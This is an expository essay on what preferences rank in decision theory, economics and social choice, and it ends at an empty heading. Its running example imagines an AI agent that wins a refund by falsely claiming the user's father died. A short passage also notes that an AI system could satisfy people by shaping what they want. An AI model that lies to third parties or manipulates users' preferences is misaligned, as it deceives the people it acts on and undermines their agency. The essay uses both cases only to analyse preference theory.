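# What preferences are about: outcomes, actions, procedures and text completions

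## What is a preference, and what can it be about?

A preference is a comparison in which someone ranks one thing above another. "Anna prefers the train to the plane" expresses a preference, but "Anna likes trains" does not, because it doesn't compare trains with anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, which distinguishes them from statements of fact and from claims that one thing is better than another regardless of who is judging. Economics, decision theory, moral philosophy and social choice theory (the study of how to combine many people's rankings into one) all build on such comparisons.

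These fields differ over what people rank. Economists usually work with bundles of goods. In Leonard Savage's decision theory, people rank acts, which he defines as assignments of outcomes to states of the world, while in Richard Jeffrey's they rank propositions. Preference logic covers comparisons of objects, situations and actions, among other things, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025). In the newest field, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank pieces of text. They compare answers, developers fit a scoring model to the comparisons, and a language model then learns to write answers that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF as one component of post-training, which makes a language model more useful once it has learned to continue text.

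The object of a preference is the kind of thing it ranks, and the choice of object determines which wishes a theory can represent. For example, a traveller may want her money back and also want nobody to lie on her behalf. A theory that ranks only sums of money can represent the first wish but not the second.

### A ranking needs a set

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, introduce preferences through an imaginary questionnaire. Fix a set X of alternatives. For every pair x and y in X, the questionnaire offers a person three answers: I prefer x to y, I prefer y to x, or I regard them as equally desirable. Write x ≽ y, "x is at least as desirable as y", if she gives the first answer or the last. Strict preference, x ≻ y, then means that x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not; indifference, x ~ y, means that both hold. The relation ≽ counts as a preference relation if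 it has two properties:

- **Completeness:** for all x and y in X, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x (or both).
- **Transitivity:** for all x, y and z in X, if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.

A utility function represents the same ranking by giving each member x of X a number u(x), such that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. If X is finite, every preference relation has a utility function, which can be built by assigning 1 to the least preferred alternatives, 2 to the least preferred of those that remain, and so on. Some preference relations on infinite sets have no utility function. Osborne and Rubinstein's counterexample ranks the points of a square by their first coordinate and uses the second only to break ties. A utility function for this ranking would need a separate interval of numbers for each value of the first coordinate, but there are uncountably many such values and the number line can hold only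 countably many non-overlapping intervals.

The numbers show only the order, so any other numbers in the same order would work equally well. Utility in this sense is "merely an indicator of an alternative's location in a preference ranking", as the economics chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* puts it. It is not pleasure or anything else that people pursue.

Both properties open with "for all x and y in X", so we can't say whether a person's preferences satisfy them until we specify X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes completeness as fairly compelling when every option is an investment portfolio, but much less so when the options include all kinds of states of affairs and a person has to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty.

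How finely X divides things matters too. Osborne and Rubinstein retell a story from Luce and Raiffa about a diner in a strange city. The waiter offers salmon at $2.50 or steak at $4.00, and the diner, unsure of the place, takes the salmon. When the waiter returns to say that the kitchen also has fried snails and frog's legs, the diner, who detests both, switches to steak. No ranking of the four dishes fits this behaviour, because he first chooses salmon over steak and then steak over salmon. But a kitchen that serves snails probably knows how to cook a steak. If the theorist splits steak into good and poor, a ranking of the five dishes does fit: good steak, salmon, poor steak, snails, frog's legs.

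A theorist who could split alternatives freely could explain away any violation of the axioms. Suppose Jack prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, which violates transitivity. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* points out that the violation disappears if x is split into two alternatives, "x when the other option is y" and "x when the other option is z". So the axioms constrain preferences only if there is a rule about which differences make alternatives distinct, and that rule has to come from outside the axioms.

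People do not always define the alternatives as the theorist does either. Osborne and Rubinstein asked visitors to a website to make 36 comparisons between holiday packages. Of the roughly 1,300 who responded, only 15% never violated transitivity. A quarter of the respondents violated it on a set of three packages, two of which were the same weekend in Paris with the same hotel, food and price listed in a different order. Almost everyone called those two equally good, yet many ranked them differently against the third. Some respondents seem to have ranked the packages partly by how they were worded.

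### Choice or judgement

The formal definitions leave open what a preference is. On the choice reading, a preference is a pattern in behaviour, so preferring x to y means picking x when y is also available. Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference this way and drop talk of mental states, and economists call this approach revealed preference. On the judgement reading, a preference is a mental judgement that x is better or more worth choosing, which combines with beliefs to produce a choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists another possibility, that a preference is just liking one thing more than another.

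The two main readings of preference, as choice and as judgement, differ on completeness. If preferences are choices, completeness is almost guaranteed, because someone who has to choose will end up choosing something. If they are judgements, it can fail, because a person may not have formed one. Most philosophers and decision theorists favour the judgement reading, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, although revealed preference has recent defenders, at least for empirical economics.

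One argument for the judgement reading is that people make mistakes. A woman who prefers x to y may still take y because she wrongly believes that x is not on offer, so her choice doesn't match her preference. Another is that people have preferences about things they don't choose, such as the weather, which lottery prize they win and, in an example of Osborne and Rubinstein's, the actions of others. A defender of the choice reading can answer that telling an interviewer what one prefers is also behaviour, and so also data. That answer accounts for these preferences, but only by relying on what people report about options they never faced.

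People's choices seldom reveal their preferences about how others treat them. A patient, for example, can rarely choose whether her diagnosis comes with a candid explanation. If only her actual choices count as evidence, there will be little evidence of her view of how the doctor dealt with her, however strongly she holds it.

### One refund, two ways of getting it

Suppose Maria asks an AI agent (a system that can send messages and take other steps on her behalf) to recover 200 euros from an airline for a trip she cancelled. The agent could request the refund by truthfully explaining that her plans changed, or by falsely claiming that her father died. In either case, the airline pays the 200 euros, and the agent sends Maria the same closing message saying that the refund has come through.

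| What a theory might rank | Honest request | Invented death | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's bundle of goods | 200 euros more | 200 euros more | Yes |
| The final text | The closing message | The closing message | Yes |
| The agent's act | Gives the true reason | Invents a death | No |
| The procedure | The airline decides on true information | The airline decides on false information | No |
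| The social state (how things stand for everyone) | Airline staff know why she cancelled | Airline staff believe her father is dead | No |

"Act" here has its everyday meaning of what the agent does, not Savage's technical one. The social state differs only if its description includes what people believe. A list of only who holds how much money would be the same in both cases, with Maria up 200 euros and the airline down 200. The term "final text" also needs care, because the agent wrote the email to the airline too, and that email is very different in the two cases.

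If a theory turns two cases into the same object, it cannot represent a preference between them. Let g be the function that turns each case into the object the theory ranks. For bundles of goods, g(honest) = g(lie) = "200 euros more", so every utility function u on bundles must give u(g(honest)) = u(g(lie)). Collecting more data or fitting a better u will not break the tie. Suppose a second user, Tom, unlike Maria, does not care how the agent got the money. A theory of bundles classifies both as indifferent. This is correct for Tom, but for Maria it is an artefact of the list of alternatives, and nothing inside the theory could reveal the error.

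An obvious fix is to include the method in the description of the result, so that "200 euros obtained by a lie" and "200 euros obtained honestly" become separate alternatives, much as the diner's steak was treated as two alternatives. Amartya Sen uses the term "comprehensive outcome" for a result described together with the process that produced it.

### Wanting a procedure for its results, or for itself

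Maria could prefer the honest request for different reasons. She may fear that the airline will ask for a death certificate, close her account and take the money back. Her preference for honesty is then instrumental, because she wants the procedure for what it leads to. Or she may object to anyone using her father's death as a bargaining tool, whatever the outcome, in which case her preference is non-instrumental. Most people in her position would probably feel some of both.

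Many preferences, including those over goods, are instrumental. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, whether somebody would rather have a load of wood or a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to heat a room, build a shelter or make a sculpture. Such preferences shift with beliefs. Investors who want a company's shares for the return will rank them differently after the company settles a lawsuit, even though they value money as much as before.

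We can therefore tell the two apart by holding all the results fixed and checking whether the preference remains. The refund example above holds the 200 euros and the closing message fixed, but not the later risks. We can fix those too by supposing that the airline never checks and nobody ever finds out. Maria wanted honesty for itself if she still prefers the honest request, and as a precaution if she no longer cares. Her choices in ordinary conditions would not show which is true, because she picks the honest request either way.

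The same ambiguity exists in AI research, where a reward function gives situations and actions numerical scores for a system to maximise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that researchers sometimes use reward to mean how desirable a state or action is in itself, and sometimes to mean its instrumental value, as when a designer adds bonus points to steer a learner towards a distant goal. A positive score for "told the airline the truth" could mean either, but a designer who meant it as a steering bonus would have no reason to keep it once lying worked just as well.

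### Judging acts by their outcomes alone

In moral philosophy, consequentialism is the view that acts should be judged only by their outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* explains that this rules out judging an act by its circumstances, its intrinsic nature, or anything that happened before it, such as a promise. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rival views hold that morality is about duty, respect for rights or some other standard, whatever the consequences. An agent can have a utility function without being a consequentialist. The Alignment Forum's page on the subject notes that utility functions can also implement theories close to deontology, the ethics of duty. This follows from the definitions above, because X may contain acts and u may assign the lowest value to lies.

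The ranking then depends on what counts as an outcome. Classic utilitarianism, the best-known consequentialist theory, counts only pleasure and pain. If the invented death causes nobody any pain, the theory gives no reason to rank Maria's two refunds differently. Other consequentialists hold that false belief is bad in itself. They consider deception instrumentally bad because it produces false beliefs, so they rank the honest request higher.

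In the standard transplant case, the verdict depends on how deaths are ranked and what caused them. A surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others who will otherwise die. If only the number of deaths counts, the surgeon should operate, because one death is better than five. If a killing is a worse outcome than five deaths that are not killings, the surgeon should not operate. But if the five need organs because someone tried to murder them, their deaths would be killings too, and this second ranking also favours operating.

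A related difficulty arises in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes the common standard of success as reliably producing outcomes that people judge desirable or acceptable. It argues that a standard based solely on satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that succeeds by shaping what they want, since in both cases people get what they say they prefer.

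Even reference works differ on what counts as an outcome. The Stanford entry contrasts an act's consequences with the act's own nature. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines an action's overall consequences as everything the action brings about, "including the action itself". By that definition, the lie to the airline would be part of the outcome of telling it. Sosa (1993), in *Consequences of Consequentialism*, defends a similarly broad conception. Sosa accepts that almost any ethicist might be able to embrace the resulting theory, and thinks this may be a virtue.

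## What do economics and decision theory rank?

General equilibrium theory, the part of economics that explains all of an economy's prices together, starts from consumers who rank baskets of goods. With n commodities, a basket is a list of quantities, x = (x₁, …, xₙ). At prices p = (p₁, …, pₙ), it costs p·x = p₁x₁ + … + pₙxₙ. A consumer with wealth w buys the basket she ranks highest among those that cost no more than w. If a loaf of bread costs 2 euros and a cheese costs 3, she can spend 12 euros on six loaves, four cheeses, or three loaves and two cheeses, and her preferences determine which she buys.

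Debreu's *Four Aspects of the Mathematical Theory of Economic Equilibrium* (1975) defines a commodity as a good or service with specified physical characteristics, delivered at a specified date and place if a specified event occurs. An umbrella delivered in Lisbon on Monday if it rains is therefore a different commodity from the same umbrella delivered there on Monday if it stays dry. Two goods, three dates, two places and two possible events make 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 commodities. Work also goes into the basket, as a negative quantity of some type of labour. According to Safra's *Contingent Commodities*, Kenneth Arrow introduced the condition about events in 1953, which extended the theory to cover uncertainty where it had previously assumed that everything was known in advance.

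Under this definition, a theorist could list a truthful refund request and an untruthful one as separate services. But every commodity in the theory has a price, and Maria faces no market price for telling the truth. A shirt from a factory with decent working conditions fits the theory more easily, provided that shops label it and sell it separately.

### Why each consumer ranks only her own basket

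The standard theory leaves other people's baskets out of a consumer's ranking, partly because of the evidence economists rely on. Early in the twentieth century, they came to doubt that utility could be measured. Vilfredo Pareto and others held that only people's choices gave a secure basis for claims about it, as the online textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains. Purchases are choices that leave records, and they mostly show what people want for themselves. Leaving out other people's baskets also simplifies the mathematics. If each consumer cares only about her own basket, her demand depends only on prices and her own wealth. Economists can then add up everyone's demand, subtract what people already own, and look for prices at which the difference is zero.

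Some of the theory's best-known results need this restriction. Here, an allocation is stable if no group of people could withdraw, share out only what its members own, and make every member better off. Economists call the set of stable allocations the core. Debreu notes that every market equilibrium is stable. To prove this, let eₐ be what person a owns at the start, and let p be the market prices. Suppose a group could give each member a basket yₐ that she strictly prefers to the one she bought. Then yₐ must have been too expensive for her, p·yₐ > p·eₐ, because otherwise she would have bought it. In total, the new baskets therefore cost more than everything the group owns. But they contain exactly what the group owns, so they must also cost the same. This is a contradiction, so no such group can exist.

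The phrase "otherwise she would have bought it" depends on the assumption that everything a person cares about is in her own basket. Suppose Anna and Clara own ten loaves each and Ben has none, and that both women value a loaf for Ben at 0.6 of a loaf for themselves. If either woman alone gives Ben a loaf, she loses 1 and gains 0.6, so both keep their loaves. If both give one, Ben gets two loaves, and each woman loses 1 and gains 1.2. All three prefer this to the market result, but neither woman has a reason to give alone.

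So the prediction that markets leave no mutually beneficial reallocation undone depends on people caring only about their own baskets, but the idea of equilibrium does not. Debreu also describes a more general model in which each agent responds to what all the others do, and that model can include Anna's concern about Ben.

### Characteristics instead of goods

Lancaster (1976), in *A New Approach to Consumer Theory*, argues that consumers rank the characteristics of goods rather than the goods themselves. Each good supplies several characteristics in fixed proportions. A basket of goods x supplies the characteristics z = Bx, where the matrix B records how much of each characteristic one unit of each good contains. Consumers rank the possible values of z.

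Suppose that consumers care only about sweetness and vitamin C. A glass of juice supplies two units of sweetness and one of vitamin C, a sugar cube supplies one unit of sweetness, and a vitamin tablet supplies one unit of vitamin C. Two sugar cubes and a tablet supply the same amounts as the juice, so a consumer must be indifferent between them. Anyone who prefers the juice must care about some other characteristic. The assumption lets an economist predict how people will rank a new drink from its sweetness and vitamin C content, before anyone has bought it.

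*Goods Versus Characteristics* explains that economists can test both models against purchase records, but that the tests often rule out very little unless relative prices vary enough. The records may therefore not show which model is right.

### Lotteries and strength of preference

A ranking of baskets shows which one someone prefers but not by how much. The size of the difference matters when she has to weigh chances. Suppose one gamble offers even odds of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another offers even odds of 0 and 5. The first gamble has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But if the numbers show only order, we may replace 5 with 10, and the second gamble then has the higher average, 5 against 3.

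John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern solved this problem in 1944 by making lotteries, which assign a probability to each of several outcomes, the objects of preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the method with someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She is offered either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the odds are varied until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when Cardiff has a probability of 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok therefore gets 3/4 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if they are set at 1 and 5. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature, but the relative sizes of the gaps are not. Economists call such a scale cardinal.

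The method works for anyone whose preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive and satisfy two more axioms:

- **Continuity:** if C is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as A, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** if B is at least as good as A, then a lottery that gives B with probability p and otherwise C is at least as good as one that gives A with probability p and otherwise C.

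Such a person ranks lotteries by expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

Continuity sounds implausible when A is death, because few people would say that they would risk their lives for ten dollars. Yet most would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence has proved more controversial. The French economist Maurice Allais devised a case in which someone draws one of a hundred tickets:

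| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L₂ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L₃ | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L₄ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L₂ to L₁ but L₃ to L₄. No utility function fits both choices. Within each pair, both lotteries pay the same on tickets 35–100, so those tickets cancel out. Preferring L₂ then means that 0.34·u($2,400) is greater than 0.01·u($0) + 0.33·u($2,500), and preferring L₃ means that 0.34·u($2,400) is smaller.

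People defend these choices by pointing out that L₂ guarantees $2,400, so someone who draws ticket 1 in L₁ gets nothing after turning down a sure thing. If having turned down a sure thing makes the $0 worse, it is a different outcome from the $0 in L₃, and the violation disappears. John Broome and other philosophers have proposed rules for when a theorist may treat outcomes with the same payoff as different.

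### Acts and probabilities

Unlike lotteries, most decisions don't come with known probabilities. A mountaineer judging the weather, for example, has to rely on her own beliefs. Savage's theory derives those beliefs and her utilities from her preferences.

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, begins with states of the world, which are complete descriptions of whatever the person is uncertain about, and consequences, which later writers call outcomes. An act f assigns an outcome f(s) to every state s. In Savage's example, a man finds five good eggs already in a bowl and has to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten:

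| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed | Five-egg omelet |

Savage defines a consequence as "anything that may happen to the person". His examples include money, health, the approval of friends and the well-being of others, so Anna's concern for Ben fits the definition. One act can be a whole plan, such as breaking the egg into the bowl and having toast if that goes wrong.

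But Savage treats two acts as one if they have the same outcome in every state. So if Maria's honest request and the lie would succeed in the same states, he would count them as one act unless the outcomes include more than her money.

Savage's counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle. He describes a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the next election, and also if he knew the Democrats would, so he should buy it without waiting for the result. In the formal version, if two acts have the same outcomes whenever an event does not occur, changing those outcomes in the same way for both acts must not change the preference between them. The common preferences in Allais's case violate this principle because they reverse when the shared prize on tickets 35–100 changes from $2,400 to $0.

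To see how preferences can reveal beliefs, offer someone a prize if a coin lands heads, or the same prize if it lands tails. If she prefers to bet on heads, and cares about the coin only for the prize, she must think heads more likely. Savage's axioms extend this idea to every event. If her preferences satisfy them, exactly one probability function P represents her beliefs, a cardinal utility function u represents her desires, and she ranks acts by

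U(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s)), summing over the states s.

### Propositions, and one decision computed both ways

Richard Jeffrey's theory makes do with a single kind of object. A proposition is something true or false, such as "it rains" or "Maria's agent lies", and we can identify it with the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Acts, states and outcomes are all propositions in this theory, so a person can rank them against one another. An act is simply a proposition that she can make true. To find the desirability of a proposition p, divide it into mutually exclusive ways of being true, p₁, p₂ and so on, and compute

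Des(p) = Σ P(pᵢ | p) · Des(pᵢ),

where P(pᵢ | p) is the probability of pᵢ given p. Savage's formula weights outcomes by the probability of each state, whatever the person does, whereas Jeffrey's weights them by the probability given what she does.

In the handbook chapter *Decision Theory*, Thoma considers whether to spend a year living on a boat. The year is worth 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it isn't, and staying at home is worth 100. If the boat has an even chance of being seaworthy whether or not she goes, both formulas give the year a value of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, so she should go.

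The formulas can disagree if her decision affects the odds. Suppose she would look after the boat properly only if she lived on it. The chance that it is seaworthy is 0.7 if she goes and 0.3 if she stays, and she thinks there is a 0.25 chance that she will go. The overall chance that it is seaworthy is then 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.4.

| Method | Chance used | Value of going | Value of staying | Decision |
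|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savage's formula, with "seaworthy" as a state | 0.4 | 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 20 = 92 | 100 | Stay |
| Jeffrey's formula | 0.7 | 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 20 = 146 | 100 | Go |

Jeffrey's answer is clearly the sensible one here. Savage's theory can give the same answer, but only if its states don't depend on her choice. If the state is "the boat would hold up if she lived on it", with probability 0.7, his formula also gives 146. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this fix as circular. Savage wanted to derive a person's beliefs from her preferences, but to choose suitable states we must already know which states she believes are independent of her acts.

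Jeffrey's theory is disputed too, because it has people assign probabilities to their own acts, such as the 0.25 above. Isaac Levi argued that such probabilities make no sense, while James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz defended them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*.

Jeffrey's approach has an advantage for preferences about means, because his outcomes already include the act. Suppose Maria's agent has a 0.6 chance of recovering her money if it is honest and a 0.9 chance if it lies. She values an honest refund at 100, a dishonest one at 40, an honest failure at 20 and a dishonest failure at 0. The honest request is then worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68, and the lie is worth 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 0 = 36. For Tom, who values any refund at 100 and any failure at 0, the honest request is worth 60 and the lie is worth 90. The same formula represents both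 people's preferences, and they differ only in how they rank the combinations of act and result.

### Lemonade in hot weather when it is cold

A deeper difficulty with Savage's theory comes from two of its requirements. The first is that an outcome must be equally good in every state. Suppose someone is choosing between lemonade and cocoa for the weekend and enjoys lemonade more when it's hot. "I drink lemonade" then has no fixed value, so the outcomes have to include the weather. The four outcomes are now lemonade in hot weather, lemonade in cold weather, cocoa in hot weather and cocoa in cold weather.

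The other requirement is that she have preferences over every function from states to outcomes, however strange. Broome calls this the Rectangular Field Assumption. With two states and four outcomes there are 4² = 16 such functions. Only four of them make sense, because hot weather permits two of the outcomes and cold weather the other two. The remaining 12 include an act that gives her "lemonade in hot weather" when it is cold. If the weather is described more finely, a smaller share of the acts makes sense. With three kinds of weather there are six outcomes and 6³ = 216 acts, of which only eight make sense.

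Descriptions of how a result came about cause the same problem. If "200 euros from an honest request" is an outcome, some act must produce it even in a state where the airline rejects every honest request. Under the theory, we can include the method in the outcome, but Maria must then rank impossible combinations of method and circumstance.

In *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, Gaifman and Liu (2017) focus on constant acts, which give the same outcome in every state. Savage's theory needs one for each outcome, including an act that produces a good six-egg omelet even when one of the six eggs is rotten. The cook would have to rank this impossible act alongside his real options. Gaifman and Liu prove that two constant acts are enough, as long as one is better than the other and the theory assigns utilities only through acts with finitely many outcomes. This restriction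 matters little because real decisions involve finitely many outcomes, so the result removes much of the problem of ranking impossible acts. James Dreier has argued that this problem was never so serious.

Jeffrey avoids the difficulty altogether. "She drinks lemonade in hot weather, and it is cold" is true in no possible world, and his theory ranks only propositions to which the person gives a probability above zero. But preferences then reveal less about beliefs. Suppose someone thinks rain and dry weather equally likely and assigns them desirabilities of −1 and 1. We can multiply the probability of every proposition by 1 + Des/2 and divide its desirability by the same number:

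| | P(dry) | P(rain) | Des(dry) | Des(rain) | Des(dry or rain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| New numbers | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 | −2 | 0 |

Both rows represent the same preferences, and the trick also preserves the order of all other propositions, provided they all have desirabilities above −2. We therefore cannot tell from this person's ranking whether she thinks dry weather is as likely as rain or three times as likely.

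The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this lack of uniqueness may be a main reason why economists have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory, since many distrust claims about beliefs that go beyond what preferences reveal. The objection is weaker for anyone who accepts evidence of belief besides preferences. Joyce restores uniqueness by adding axioms about which propositions a person considers more likely, and Richard Bradley does so by letting the person rank conditional statements too.

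### Menus and preference for flexibility

People also rank the sets of options they will later choose from. Someone booking a restaurant for Friday, for example, chooses a menu before she chooses a dish. Dean (2022) explains in *Preference for Commitment* that, on the standard view, a menu is as good as its best item, so V(A) = max u(x) over the dishes x in A. If steak is her favourite, a menu of steak and fish is worth the same as a menu of steak alone.

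Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studies people who may strictly prefer the larger menu. They don't yet know what they will feel like eating. If s stands for a possible future taste, a menu is worth

V(A) = Σ P(s) · max u(x, s), taking the best dish x in A for each taste s.

Suppose she is equally likely to want steak or fish on Friday, and the dish she wants is worth 10 to her and the other 0. A menu with only one of the dishes is then worth 5 on average, and a menu with both is worth 10.

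We can't infer these probabilities from her ranking of menus alone, because a 1/4 chance of wanting steak, worth 20 when she does, adds as much to the total as a 1/2 chance of something worth 10. Ahn and Sarver's *Preference for flexibility and random choice* shows that we can recover the probabilities by also observing what she orders later. Menus can also be the outcomes of Savage's acts, as in Nehring's *Preference for Flexibility in a Savage Framework* (1999), where the state of the world determines which options a person will have.

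Some people prefer a smaller menu. A dieter may choose a restaurant that serves no cake because he expects he would give in to temptation if it did. Dean calls this a preference for commitment. Such a preference violates Kreps's assumption that a menu is at least as good as any part of it.

In Kreps's formula, flexibility has value only because it lets a diner order what she turns out to want. A dish she would not order under any future taste adds nothing to the menu's value. The formula leaves out any value she places on choosing her own dinner rather than having someone choose it for her.

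## What does social choice theory rank, and where do rights fit?

Social choice theory combines many people's rankings into one, so everyone has to rank the same things. Rankings of personal baskets of goods don't meet this requirement, because each person ranks only baskets for themselves. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow had people rank social states instead. A social state is a complete description of how much of each commodity every person has, how much work every person does, how much of each resource goes into each kind of production, and what people do collectively, from city services to putting up statues.

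In the earlier example, Anna, Ben and Clara have (10, 0, 10) loaves. As a consumer, Anna must be indifferent between this and (10, 5, 5), since she has ten loaves in both, but as a member of Arrow's society she can prefer the second. Arrow called a person's ranking by her own consumption her "tastes". His theory combines people's "values", which are their rankings of whole states, including their views on fairness.

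### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is the obvious way to combine rankings, but it can go in circles. Suppose Anna ranks three states in the order x, y, z, Ben in the order y, z, x, and Clara in the order z, x, y. Two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x. Arrow asked whether any rule could do better, given four conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule gives a complete and transitive social ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
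- **Pareto principle:** if everyone prefers x to y, so does society.
- **Independence:** society's ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x and y.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no person whose strict preferences society always follows.

Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all four if there are at least three states and at least two people (but not infinitely many).

A points system shows how independence can fail. Suppose each person gives two points to her first choice, one to her second and none to her last. If one person ranks x, y, z and another ranks y, x, z, then x and y tie at three points each. Suppose the second person then moves z above x, making her ranking y, z, x. Now y beats x by three points to two, even though neither person has changed how she ranks x against y.

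In his 1998 Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen attributes the impossibility largely to how little information the rule receives. The rule takes in each person's ranking, but not whether Ben would gain more from a loaf than Anna would lose by giving it up. In the 1930s, Lionel Robbins and others persuaded economists that such comparisons between people had no scientific basis. Sen argues that even rough comparisons are enough for reasoned social judgements.

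### Should preferences about other people's lives count?

People's rankings of social states include opinions about how others should live. Arrow's unrestricted domain allows all of these opinions, whether kind, spiteful or nosy. Two writers argued for excluding some of them.

John Harsanyi, an economist and a utilitarian, proposed in 1977 to exclude antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. He based utilitarianism on goodwill towards everyone, and concluded that goodwill towards a sadist doesn't require helping him hurt people. He later excluded all preferences about other people's lives, including benevolent ones.

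The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called these external preferences. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he distinguished them from personal preferences, which concern a person's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. Forty people want to swim, 50 want to see plays, and 20 would use neither but vote for the pool because they admire athletes. The pool wins by 60 to 50. Dworkin objected that this counts the swimmers twice, once for their own wishes and again for other people's wish that they get what they want. In his view, rights protect people from decisions that external preferences are likely to settle, because a vote can't separate external preferences from personal ones.

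H. L. A. Hart replied that nobody is counted twice in such a vote. Each swimmer and each admirer has one vote, and ignoring the admirers would count them less than once. Hart seems right about the arithmetic. Dworkin could still argue that an admirer's opinion gives the swimmers no better claim to the money, but that is an argument about which reasons matter.

Excluding external preferences also has a drawback, because it removes Anna's wish that Ben should have bread along with the bigot's wish that he should not. It would remove part of Maria's objection to the invented death too. Her wish that nobody should use her father as a bargaining tool is arguably personal, but her wish that the airline's staff should not be deceived is about other people.

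### The prude, the lewd reader and one book

*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) showed that preferences about other people's lives can bring liberty into conflict with unanimity. Sen's example has a prude, a lewd reader and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The three possible states are that the prude reads it (a), the lewd reader reads it (b), or nobody does (c).

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
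|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | c: nobody reads it | a: the prude reads it | b: the lewd reader reads it |
| Lewd reader | a: the prude reads it | b: the lewd reader reads it | c: nobody reads it |

The prude would prefer that nobody read the book, but would rather read it himself than expose the lewd reader to it. The lewd reader thinks that reading it would do the prude good, and that leaving it unread would be a waste.

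Now suppose that society respects each person's right to decide whether he reads a book, and also respects unanimous preferences:

1. States b and c differ only in whether the lewd reader reads. He prefers to, so society must rank b above c.
2. States a and c differ only in whether the prude reads. He prefers not to, so society must rank c above a.
3. Both people prefer a to b, so by the Pareto principle society must rank a above b.

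Society therefore ranks a above b, b above c, and c above a, so whichever state it picks, another ranks higher. Choosing a makes the prude read against his will, choosing c denies the lewd reader his book, and choosing b gives both people a state they like less than a.

The general theorem assumes very little liberty, only that two people each have the final say over one pair of states. No rule can then satisfy the Pareto principle and avoid cycles for every combination of rankings. The proof uses neither Arrow's independence condition nor full transitivity.

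Comparing how strongly people feel helps with Arrow's theorem but not here. Sen points out that a person has a claim to decide what he reads because it is his own reading, not because he cares about it more than his neighbour does.

Dworkin's exclusion of external preferences removes the conflict in this example. If only each man's wishes about his own reading count, the prude wants not to read and the lewd reader wants to read. Both then favour b over a, which is also what their rights require. But both men actually prefer a to b, so this solution overrules a preference they share.

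### Nozick: rights limit the choice

Robert Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights should not enter the social ranking. On his view, people first exercise their rights, which fixes certain features of the world, and society may then rank the possibilities that remain.

If the prude leaves the book alone and the lewd reader picks it up, a and c are ruled out and only b remains, so society has nothing to decide about the book. It could still choose a colour for the town hall by ranking "b with a white town hall" against "b with a yellow town hall". Society never ranks a, b and c against one another, so no cycle arises. Nozick also doubted that a society can choose anything. According to The New York Review of Books, he argued that there are only individuals.

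Sen accepts that liberty has what he calls a process aspect, which is being in charge of one's own choices whatever their results. But he holds that it also has an opportunity aspect, which is actually getting what one would choose in one's private life. A theory based only on who was in charge leaves out the opportunity aspect. Moving rights out of the ranking also doesn't remove the conflict with the Pareto principle, because Nozick's procedure leads to b even though both people would rather have a.

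Sen had also argued in *Rights and Agency* (1982) that strict constraints give the wrong answer when one violation could prevent a much worse one. In his example, Donna can save Ali from being beaten by a gang only by breaking into another man's office to find out where Ali is. If rights only restrict what Donna may do, the break-in is forbidden, and preventing the beating gives her no reason to do it. Sen concluded that people should include the fulfilment and violation of rights when they judge a state of affairs.

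### Rights as permissions to act

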